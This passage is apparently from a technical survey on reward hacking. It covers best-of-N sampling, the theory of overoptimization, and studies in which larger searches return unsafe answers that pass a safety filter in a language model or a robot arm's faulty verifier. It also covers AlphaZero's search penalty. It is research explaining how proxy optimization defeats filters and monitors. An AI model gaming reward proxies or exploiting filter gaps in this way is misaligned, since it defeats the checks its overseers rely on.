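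Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to N = 60,000. The fitted values changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β, which delays the fall in gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method can't simply be used for the other.

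Regressional Goodhart alone doesn't explain the fall in the gold score, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would lower the initial slope but the gold score would keep rising. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Scores on individual questions don't follow the average curve. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten drafts, the search chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, although a sponge is the riddle's usual answer. As Gao and colleagues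 acknowledge, the curves don't show the gold model's own errors about what people want. They also caution against extrapolating to systems capable of adversarial strategies, which their models were too weak to carry out.

An average gold score is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In the one-in-a-million example, average quality could be close to its peak at N = 10,000 while one reply in 100 is harmful.

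### How many candidates a reward model can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much more in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts.

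Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL divergence that the search may use, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most:

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, comes from the search. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about σ × √(2 ln N) above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N for large N. This explains why gold scores at first rise with the square root of the KL divergence. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and in this model the comparisons contain no information about other answers. More drafts cannot raise this limit once the search has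 used all the information in the comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(pM), which for best-of-N means increasing N roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the procedure they construct to get close to the ceiling runs out of information sooner, when N is around p × √(2M). On this theory, ten times as much data would justify three to ten times as many drafts.

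More data helps only a little. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 37%. In the experiments, each proxy's highest gold score did grow slowly with more data. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test favored neither. For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless comparisons, the test favored √(ln M). The true rewards were not exactly bell-shaped in the four prompts the researchers examined, so the theory fits better than its assumptions would suggest.

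The theorem limits the gain but does not imply that quality falls after the gain reaches that limit. Whether it falls depends on how the reward model scores answers unlike those in its training data.

### Is a fall inevitable?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe reward hacking, their term for overoptimization, as inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-N. Their theorem is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. It concludes that, as the search gets stronger, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This allows four outcomes:

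- true reward rises throughout
- it rises and then falls, which is reward hacking
- it falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking"
- it falls throughout

The theorem places two conditions on the search, and best-of-N satisfies both. First, a stronger search must favor higher-scoring outputs over lower-scoring ones, by a factor that increases with the difference in score. Second, when the search gets slightly stronger, the relative change in an output's probability must increase smoothly with its score. The theorem also requires the true reward to be bounded and never negative.

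Increasing N slightly shifts probability from outputs with a score quantile below e^(−1/N) to those above it. At N = 100, the top 1% gains probability and the rest lose it. More search improves quality as long as the outputs gaining probability are truly better, on a suitable average, than those losing it. Quality reaches its turning point when the two averages are equal.

However, this balance can occur more than once, and the theorem as stated is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 for the lowest-scoring 90% of outputs, 1 for nearly all of the top 10%, 0 for nearly all of the top 0.1%, and 1 again for the top one in a million. Such a proxy would usually recognize good answers, give even higher scores to a class of worthless ones, and rank a few excellent ones above those. The average true reward under best-of-N would then be:

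| N | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 |

This reward is bounded and never negative, but the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This assumption may be reasonable for many reward models, but developers would have to check it, or they might find one safe-looking peak and miss a different pattern at larger budgets.

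Khalaf and colleagues also ran experiments with small language models. In one, they made the proxy match the true reward exactly except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, plain best-of-N did noticeably worse than a softer selection rule once there were about 50 drafts or more. In another, they trained proxies on a gold model's comparisons, with some labels deliberately wrong. With some of these proxies, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall as the number of drafts grew. When a proxy conflicted with the gold score from the start, it was best not to search at all.

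### Correct and incorrect answers compete at the top

For problems with checkable answers, we can say more about which pattern to expect by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect drafts, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* does (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026). If a fraction p of the base policy's answers to a problem is correct, N drafts contain about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

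Let p be the accuracy of a single draft, and let P be the probability that the reward model scores a random correct answer higher than a random incorrect one. With two drafts, the search succeeds if both are correct, or if exactly one is correct and it scores higher, so the accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)P. The gain over a single draft is p(1 − p)(2P − 1), so adding a second draft helps exactly when P is above one half.

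With very many drafts, typical answers no longer matter. Only the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers can win, so the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. These two tests are independent of each other, which gives four patterns. The last column shows when each one occurs if both sets of scores follow bell curves, with "spread" meaning standard deviation:

| From one draft to two | With very many drafts | Typical pattern | Scores of correct answers |
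|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Accuracy approaches 100% | Steady improvement | Higher mean, larger spread |
| Worsens | Accuracy approaches 100% | Fall, then recovery | Lower mean, larger spread |
| Improves | Accuracy approaches 0% | Rise, then fall | Higher mean, smaller spread |
| Worsens | Accuracy approaches 0% | Steady decline | Lower mean, smaller spread |

When N is large enough, the top-scoring answer almost always comes from the group with the larger spread in scores, however far behind its mean is. If the spreads are exactly equal, it comes from the group with the higher mean. A reward model can therefore rank pairs of answers very well and still choose a wrong answer almost every time at a large enough N. Tests that only compare two answers at a time would not reveal this problem.

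Even when the correct answers win, the error shrinks more slowly with a reward model than with a perfect checker. A search with a perfect checker fails only if none of the N drafts is correct, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that when a reward model's scores follow a bell curve, the error shrinks roughly like a power of N, or more slowly.

### The turnover formula

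In the pattern that rises and then falls, we can estimate when the incorrect answers catch up. The highest of N draws from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ is roughly μ + σ × √(2 ln N). Writing c for correct and w for wrong, the two highest scores are equal when:

μ_c + σ_c × √(2 ln N) = μ_w + σ_w × √(2 ln N)

Moving the means to one side and the spreads to the other gives √(2 ln N) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c). Squaring, halving and taking the exponential gives the turnover point:

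n* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 × (spread gap)²))

With a mean gap of 1, small changes in the spread gap have enormous effects:

| Spread gap | n* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | about 260 |
| 0.2 | about 270,000 |
| 0.1 | about 5 × 10^21 |

At a spread gap of 0.1, nobody will ever draw enough answers to reach the turnover, so the failure is only theoretical, but at 0.5 an ordinary search budget is enough to reach it. Because the formula is so sensitive to this gap, small errors in measuring the spreads can make a predicted limit wrong by orders of magnitude.

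The turnover point is also not the best value of N. It marks where the highest incorrect score is expected to catch up with the highest correct one, and it ignores the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy can begin to fall much earlier. For example, let half of the answers be correct, with a mean score of 1 and a spread of 1, and let the incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.3. Calculating the accuracy numerically gives:

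| N | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 16 | about 71% |
| 260 | about 64% |
| 10,000 | about 43% |

Accuracy peaks near N = 16, although n* is about 260. In this example, once an answer's score passes about 2.4, a higher score makes it less likely to be correct, and the search starts finding such answers regularly long before N reaches n*. Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the best N in their simulations, so the size of the discrepancy depends on the numbers chosen. A developer who used n* as a safety limit could still go well past the peak.

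### What happens with real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They scored the answers with six reward models that rank near the top of a public leaderboard, and simulated best-of-N by drawing repeatedly from each set of 10,000.

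In 89% of cases, the correct answers had a higher mean score than the incorrect ones. In 71%, they also had a smaller spread, and this combination is the condition for accuracy to rise and eventually fall. The opposite combination, under which accuracy should fall first and then recover, occurred in about 1% of cases.

It would be easy to conclude that more search usually backfires, but the accuracy figures point the other way. For four of the six reward models, the researchers list accuracy over all problems as N rises from 32 to 8,192, and it improves at every step:

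| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Problems with reward hacking, N = 32 | Problems with reward hacking, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI, 8 billion parameters | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

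The last two columns cover only the problems on which reward hacking occurred. The researchers selected these problems by outcome, so accuracy was guaranteed to fall, and the columns don't measure how common such problems are. Still, they show that overall accuracy can rise while the search goes from sometimes right to nearly always wrong on particular problems. A developer who monitored only overall accuracy would see no reason to stop at 8,192 samples.

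Accuracy kept improving even though 71% of cases met the condition for an eventual fall, probably for two reasons. For many problems, accuracy may not start to fall until far beyond 8,192 drafts. Scores also often don't follow a bell curve. When the smallest Skywork model scored mathematics answers written by the language model Pythia-12B, the scores passed a standard statistical test for a bell curve in 45% of the sets of correct answers and only 23% of the sets of incorrect ones. The theory still applies to other distributions, but the spread then doesn't reliably show which group has the stronger upper tail.

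The turnover also depends heavily on the reward model. For mathematics answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, putting the reported average means and variances into the formula gives a turnover of about 4 for the RAMO reward model. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model it gives roughly 25,000, although rounding in the reported figures could change this severalfold. The 4-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores were more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so the formula predicts no turnover. The researchers did find reward hacking particularly often with RAMO.

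## Safety failures as more candidates are drawn: a filtered language model and a robot arm

A search can raise the average quality of a system's outputs and still return a dangerous one. So developers often add a safety filter, a second model that rejects candidates it classifies as unsafe. The search then returns the highest-scoring candidate that passes.

Two 2026 studies measured how often the selected output was unsafe as the number of candidates, N, grew. One gave harmful requests to a language model, and the other used a simulated robot arm. In both studies, a larger N reduced safety in some settings and improved it in others.

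### Contamination and amplification

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study best-of-N sampling with such a filter. If no candidate passes the filter, the system abstains. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns an unsafe output that passed the filter.

This failure has two stages. First, the filter lets some unsafe outputs through (contamination). Then the reward model ranks those outputs above safe ones, so they make up a larger share of the returned outputs than of the outputs that passed the filter (amplification).

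Suppose the mail-order shop adds a filter that catches 90% of false refunds and passes all other drafts. False refunds make up 1% of drafts, so 0.1% of drafts are false refunds that get past the filter. With one draft per email, about one email in 1,000 contains a false refund. But the scoring program ranks false refunds first, so the share of emails with one rises to about 10% with 100 drafts and 63% with 1,000. Without the filter, it reaches 63% with 100 drafts. The filter lets the shop draw ten times as many drafts at the same risk, but the risk still grows with the number of drafts.

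In most real cases, an unsafe output doesn't automatically get the top score. To cover these cases, choose any score t. Let a be the probability that a single draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe draft. Then:

probability of returning an unsafe output ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

The first term is the probability that no safe survivor scores above t. The second is the probability that no survivor does. Their difference is the probability that at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe one does, so that an unsafe draft is selected. For example, if 1% of drafts are unsafe survivors that outscore every safe one, we can choose t so that a = 0 and b = 0.01. The probability of failure is then at least 63% with 100 drafts and 99% with 500.

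A matching upper bound uses the opposite event, in which a safe survivor scores above some threshold and no unsafe survivor does. With very many drafts, the result depends on which group has the stronger upper tail of scores, as it does when the two groups are correct and incorrect answers.

### How many drafts make a failure likely

Wachi and colleagues use a simple example to show that a large search is likely to return an unsafe output even if the base policy rarely produces one. The base policy has two possible outputs, and both pass the filter. One is unsafe, has probability ε, and gets a slightly higher proxy score than the other. As in the one-in-a-million example, the search returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the N drafts, so the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This is at least 1 − δ once N reaches ln(1/δ)/ε, so about 3/ε drafts are enough for a 95% chance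 of failure.

The filter and the reward model in this example are very accurate on average. Their root-mean-square errors are proportional to √ε, so they approach zero as the unsafe output becomes rarer. But drawing on the order of 1/ε candidates still makes failure likely, so high accuracy on randomly drawn outputs is weak evidence that a large search will be safe.

The general cap on best-of-N is also a reason to keep the search weak here, since it limits the probability of returning an unsafe output to N × ε. If ε is 0.0001, a search with ten drafts fails at most 0.1% of the time, however bad the reward model is. A developer who knows ε can choose N to keep this risk acceptably low. But ε covers only unsafe outputs that the filter misses, so measuring it requires a better way to recognize them, such as careful human review.

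### A simulated example

Wachi and colleagues also simulated a case in which unsafe drafts usually score lower than safe ones. The filter correctly rejects 60% of all drafts. Another 39% are safe and pass, and the remaining 1% are unsafe but also pass. Safe survivors have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The proxy score is the true reward plus bell-curve noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe survivors and 1.0 for unsafe ones, so a few unsafe drafts get scores that are far too high.

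| N | Share of returned outputs that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 100 | about 14% |
| 1,000 | about 69% |
| 8,192 | 99.96% |

The first and last rows are simulation results, and the middle two were calculated directly with the same settings. At N = 8,192 and t = 1.8, the lower bound above on the failure rate is about 99%, close to the actual rate. The average true reward of the returned outputs fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Choosing a survivor at random kept the failure rate near its starting value, so the increase came from selecting by score.

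With the same contaminated set of survivors, more search can make the output much safer or much more dangerous, depending on the noise. When unsafe drafts had the same noise as safe ones, the failure rate fell to zero by N = 32. When the noise for unsafe drafts had a standard deviation of 0.6, the failure rate was about 70% at N = 8,192.

### A language model that receives harmful requests

To test real models, Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful requests from three public test collections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if another model, the HarmBench classifier, labeled it so. They averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the answers.

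With one draft, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe, compared with 13.4% of the returned answers with 256 drafts. The proxy score rose with the number of drafts, but a separate rating by GPT-5 mini, which penalized unsafe and useless answers, got worse.

The researchers then replaced Beaver with a Skywork reward model and kept the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels. This time the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. To explain the difference, they separated two ways in which an unsafe answer can win:

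| | 1 draft | 256 drafts, Beaver | 256 drafts, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe answers passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (figures rounded separately) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

More drafts helped in the first case because the system nearly always had at least one safe answer to choose from. They hurt in the second case because each extra draft was another chance for an unsafe answer to score highest with the reward model. The benefit was larger than the harm with Skywork and smaller with Beaver.

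### Why the reward model reversed the trend

A likely reason for the difference is how developers trained the two reward models. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained Beaver only on judgments of helpfulness and used a separate cost model for harmlessness. In their example, someone asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness may well give its highest scores to detailed answers to harmful requests.

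The Skywork model learned from a broader set of preferences. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) selected 26 million comparisons from a larger collection with help from human annotators and language models. They tested the finished models on safety, among other qualities. However, Wachi and colleagues didn't test whether the training data caused the reversal, and the two reward models also differ in other ways.

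The reversal shows that N alone doesn't determine whether more search is dangerous. Both searches had the same limit on how much they could raise the probability of an unsafe answer, but one became less safe and the other safer. With Skywork, a developer who allowed only one draft would have returned more unsafe answers than one who allowed 256, so a small budget was not always the safer choice. Safety could still worsen beyond 256 drafts if a few very high-scoring unsafe answers dominated the larger search.

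The increase with Beaver was also far below the worst case. When about 9% of the base policy's answers are unsafe, the general cap allows the failure rate to reach 100% with about a dozen drafts. The measured rate was only 13.4% with 256 drafts, because Beaver usually ranked a safe answer first. But a base policy that fails this often on harmful requests isn't "rarely harmful" for them. The experiment also doesn't measure the one-in-a-million failures for which the cap matters most, because 256 drafts would hardly ever contain one.

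A second filter, Google's ShieldGemma, gave a similar but weaker result when used with Beaver. The unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, an increase not much larger than the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. These percentages exclude requests for which the system abstained. Abstentions fell from 14.2% to 1.3% as N rose, because it became easier to find an answer that passed. As a share of all requests, unsafe answers therefore rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%. A user who keeps asking for more drafts can turn some abstentions into unsafe answers.

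The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so these are not exact rates of real harm. The theory assumes independent drafts and a filter that runs once. It doesn't cover systems that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and Wachi and colleagues suggest such systems might amplify filter errors more.

### Putting safety into the score

A filter only decides whether a candidate passes, so a barely acceptable answer can still beat a clearly safe one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, include safety in the ranking. They score each answer by:

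reward − λ × estimated harm

They calibrate the weight λ on a small set of prompts so that average estimated harm stays within a chosen limit. In their experiments, this improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and best-of-N outperformed the other methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

This may help when the reward model favors unsafe answers but the harm estimate is accurate. If the harm estimate is wrong, an unsafe answer may receive little penalty, just as it might pass a faulty filter. A limit on average harm can also allow rare, severe failures. The robot experiment uses a similar combined score, with errors that the researchers could control.

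### A robot arm with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. The tasks come from a simulated benchmark that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LIBERO-Safety*. They include handing objects to a person, reaching around clutter on a table, and avoiding a human hand that is holding something. Touching an obstacle or grasping an object in an unsafe place can count as a violation.

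The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The hardest, L2, includes changes such as unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions, and Cui and colleagues left its tasks out of the training data. Khattar and colleagues ran 60 tasks across all three levels, ten times each per setting.

At each decision, the policy proposes N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates the next five control steps of each sequence and gives it two equally weighted scores, one for avoiding violations and one for progress on the task. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest total and then plans again.

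The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier's simulator. In one version, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot itself always moved in the correct simulator. Averaged over all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, the results were:

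| | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifier | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Searching with a faulty verifier therefore didn't make the robot less safe overall. The small improvements could be due to chance, since the single-candidate figures come from only 600 episodes. More clearly, the errors removed most of the possible safety benefit. A perfect verifier reduced violations by 5.8 percentage points, and the faulty ones by only 1.2.

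Some groups of tasks did get worse as N increased:

| Setting | N | Safe completion | Violations | Episodes at each N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction, L2, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Handing over a soda can, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |

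Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show what can happen but not how often. The samples are also small. In the first row, episodes with a violation rose from five to nine. The 60 tasks cover twelve combinations of task type and difficulty, and the researchers tested each with three kinds of error and several values of N. With so many comparisons, some declines of this size would probably appear by chance.

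With 18 repetitions per task, the pattern in the human-interaction group remained. Safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, and violations rose from 13% to 20%. The pattern in the obstacle group weakened. In both groups, the average predicted score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so these declines are not clear examples of true quality falling while the proxy score rises.

The effect of a bad proxy is clearer when the robot has to place a frying pan. With position errors, the predicted score rose from 0.12 to 0.20 as N went from 5 to 75, but the actual score stayed near zero and the robot almost never completed the task. With a perfect verifier, it eventually succeeded every time, so the base policy was proposing useful movements that the faulty verifier failed to select.

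### Unsafe movements that the verifier misses

The robot can choose an unsafe movement for two reasons. The verifier may predict the violation but give the movement such a high task score that the robot chooses it anyway, or the verifier may fail to predict the violation at all, which Khattar and colleagues call a missed unsafe choice. They counted missed unsafe choices in 40 of the tasks, excluding level L2.

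For position errors, they took the saved candidates from episodes with N = 75 and repeated the selection using the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75. They discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the one with the highest task score from the rest, much as the filtered language model does. The number of missed unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. In separate episodes that used the combined score, missed unsafe choices rose with N from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too responsive.

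These numbers are small compared with the total number of decisions, which was roughly 13,000 for the position-error test if episodes had their usual length. But even the strictest threshold on the same predictions would let these movements through, because the verifier predicted no violation for any of them. More candidates probably helped the robot avoid the violations that the verifier did predict, which would explain why total violations stayed about the same.

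Part of the increase from 95 to 161 may come from how the researchers counted. With five candidates, none passed at 268 decisions, and the researchers left these out. With 75 candidates, at least one passed every time. If the excluded decisions occurred in especially dangerous situations, including them at 75 candidates would raise the count even if selection had become no worse elsewhere. The larger budget again replaced abstentions with actions, but the researchers didn't test whether stopping would have been safer.

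Changing the weights of the two scores helped only in some cases. In the human-interaction group from the table, fitted weights and a softer selection rule reduced violations at N = 75 from 18% to 4%. But across the 57 tasks not used for fitting, the new weights increased violations from 3.2% to 5.1% when the simulated arm was too weak. With position errors, the fitting procedure gave the safety score a weight of zero, presumably because the score's predictions were unreliable, and violations rose slightly.

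### Planning with rewards learned from people

Khattar and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied errors that arise when a reward model learns from comparisons between robot movements. They measured task performance rather than safety, but their results are relevant to the claim that a small search stays close to its base policy.

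Their planner starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations. At every step, it adds random noise to the policy's plan to create 256 variants and scores them all. It then computes a weighted average of the variants and takes the first action of that average. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favor high scores, ranging from gentle search, where many variants contribute, to hard search, where the planner nearly copies the top one. The strength of the search can therefore change a lot even when N stays at 256.

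In one task, the robot had to open a drawer, and the imitation policy succeeded in all ten runs. One of the researchers then compared 300 pairs of movements, and the planner used a reward model trained on those judgments. Gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but hard search never did. With hard search, the average true return was 216, 76% below the imitation policy's 898. Hard search reached 1,090 when it used the true reward, so the learned reward caused the failure.

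This happened even though the reward model agreed with 97% of the human judgments the researchers had set aside for testing. The main problem seems to be the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. A planner compares many similar movements, so it depends on the fine distinctions that these judgments don't provide. Another reward model for the same task scored 88% on such a test, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return on the planner's own candidates. Developers therefore need to test a reward model on the candidates that the search will produce.

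Bakshi and Bose also tested ordinary best-of-N sampling, with simulated judgments instead of human ones. A single noisy action gave an average return of 755 on the drawer task. With a reward model trained on 500 comparisons, best-of-16 reduced this to 530. On a plate-sliding task, results were already worse than one noisy action at N = 4. With 2,000 comparisons, best-of-N beat a single noisy action at every N they tried. On a window-opening task, hard search improved performance regardless of how many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

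These are simulations with small neural networks, most results come from ten runs, and only the two researchers provided human judgments. Still, the simulations show that a search with 4 or 16 candidates isn't necessarily weak when a robot repeats it many times. Best-of-16 can make a single action at most 16 times as likely, but this limit multiplies with each decision. It reaches 256 for a sequence of two actions, and a drawer episode has 150 decisions. In one recorded episode, hard search moved the arm into a part of the workspace that the training data didn't cover.

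Collecting judgments about the movements the search produces can reduce this problem. When Bakshi and Bose took half of 500 simulated comparisons from the planner's own movements, hard search opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 before. The average return rose from 504 to 834, still below the 898 of the imitation policy without search.

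## AlphaZero's tree search and the shrinking influence of its prior

Best-of-N sampling draws all its candidates before it compares their scores. A tree search chooses what to try next based on the scores so far, so it can spend most of its compute on one promising candidate. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go.

AlphaZero's neural network makes two predictions about any position, a prior and a value. The prior gives a probability for each legal move. The program could play by these probabilities without searching, so the prior is its base policy. The value estimates the game's result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and serves as the proxy score. The search budget N is the number of simulations per move, which Go programmers call visits.

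### How the search chooses what to simulate

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe each simulation in roughly these steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest selection score. It does the same in the next position, and so on, until the game ends or it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
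2. It adds the new position to the tree and gets the prior and value from the network. If the game has ended, it uses the actual result instead.
3. It carries this value back along the path and updates the average value and visit count of every move on it.

After N simulations, the program chooses each move with a probability equal to its share of the visits. For example, if a move received 600 of 800 visits, the program plays it 75% of the time. A move's high value affects the final choice only by increasing its visits.

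The selection score of a move a is:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, so moves that have done well get more attention.
- p(a) is the move's prior probability.
- n(a) is the number of visits the move has had. Each visit shrinks the second term.
- N is the number of simulations from this position so far. As it grows, neglected moves slowly gain in score.
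- c is a constant that sets how much exploration counts. The calculations below assume c = 1.25.

For a move with a prior of 0.001 and no visits, the second term is 0.0125 after 100 simulations and 0.125 after 10,000. It grows without limit, so the search eventually tries every move with a nonzero prior, though it takes longer to try moves with low priors.

### A penalty that fades

DeepMind's engineers designed this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a standard optimization problem. The visit shares follow the policy y that maximizes:

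expected value under y − λ_N × KL[prior, y]

The multiplier is λ_N = c√N / (A + N), where A is the number of available actions. It sets how strongly moving away from the prior is penalized.

To see why, let y(a) be action a's share of the visits. If we ignore small constants, the selection score is Q(a) + λ_N × p(a)/y(a). Frankston and Howard point out that this is also the derivative of the objective with respect to y(a). At the best policy, all these derivatives must be equal, since otherwise we could improve the objective by moving a little weight from one action to another. The search always gives the next simulation to the action with the highest score, and the extra visit lowers that score, so the scores move closer together.

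Setting them all equal to a common number α gives the solution:

y(a) = λ_N × p(a) / (α − Q(a))

If the values stayed fixed, every visit share would be within (A − 1)/(A + N) of this solution. With two actions and 100 simulations, that is about one percentage point. In a real search the values change as the tree grows, so the visit shares can lag far behind the solution.

With two actions, the weight on the penalty falls quickly:

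| N | λ_N |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 |

For large N, a hundred times as many simulations make the penalty about a tenth as strong. In the solution, a move whose value is 0.2 below the best one keeps at most λ_N/0.2 of its prior probability, which is about 61% at N = 100 and 6% at N = 10,000. With enough simulations, the search nearly eliminates any move whose value is below the best, however probable it was under the prior.

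### Why this is not quantilization

A policy that stays close to its prior sounds like a quantilizer, but the KL divergence here has the opposite order from the usual one for best-of-N. It averages over the moves the prior would choose, not the ones the search returns:

KL[prior, y] = the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/y(a)) over all actions

An action with a tiny prior contributes almost nothing to this sum, even if y always chooses it. The penalty is large only when y gives little probability to actions with a high prior.

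Suppose y puts half its weight on a one-in-a-billion action and halves the probability of everything else. Compare this with a quantilizer that has q = 0.1:

| | Half the weight on a one-in-a-billion action | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| KL[prior, y], AlphaZero's penalty | 0.69 nats | infinite |
| KL[y, prior], the usual order for best-of-N | 9.7 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Largest density ratio | 500 million | 10 |

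The first policy's penalty is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however rare the action is. The quantilizer's penalty is infinite because it gives no probability to the bottom 90% of the base policy. AlphaZero's objective therefore rules out the quantilizer, which is safer by the density-ratio measure, and accepts the more dangerous first policy with a modest penalty.

The penalty also shrinks with λ_N. Suppose the proxy rates the rare action 0.1 above all the others. Moving half the weight to it raises the expected value by 0.05 and incurs a penalty of 0.69 × λ_N, which is 0.085 at N = 100 but only 0.009 at N = 10,000. If these values were available from the start, the best policy would put half its weight on the rare action at about N = 620. That N is almost the same whether the action's prior is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Best-of-620, by contrast, would return the one-in-a-billion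 action less than once in a million decisions.

The penalty therefore does little to protect against rare actions. The protection in a real search comes instead from having to try an action before it can detect that the proxy rates that action highly.

### A trap that the search has to find

In this example with invented numbers, a program chooses between a safe action with a prior of 0.999 and a harmful one, the trap, with a prior of 0.001. Until the search tries the trap, it uses a default value for it that is 0.1 below the safe action's value. After that, it uses the proxy's value for the trap, which is too high and is 0.1 above the safe action's.

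The search first tries the trap when the trap's selection score exceeds the safe action's. Measured relative to the safe action's value, the condition is:

−0.1 + 1.25 × 0.001 × √N > 1.25 × 0.999 × √N / (1 + N)

This first holds at about N = 8,280. The trap's value then rises by 0.2 at once, and the trap receives every further simulation until about N = 440,000. It overtakes the safe action in total visits at about N = 16,560. The last column of the table shows the probability that best-of-N returns the trap if it ranks the trap first:

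| N | Trap's share of visits in the tree search | Probability of the trap with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 10% |
| 693 | 0% | 50% |
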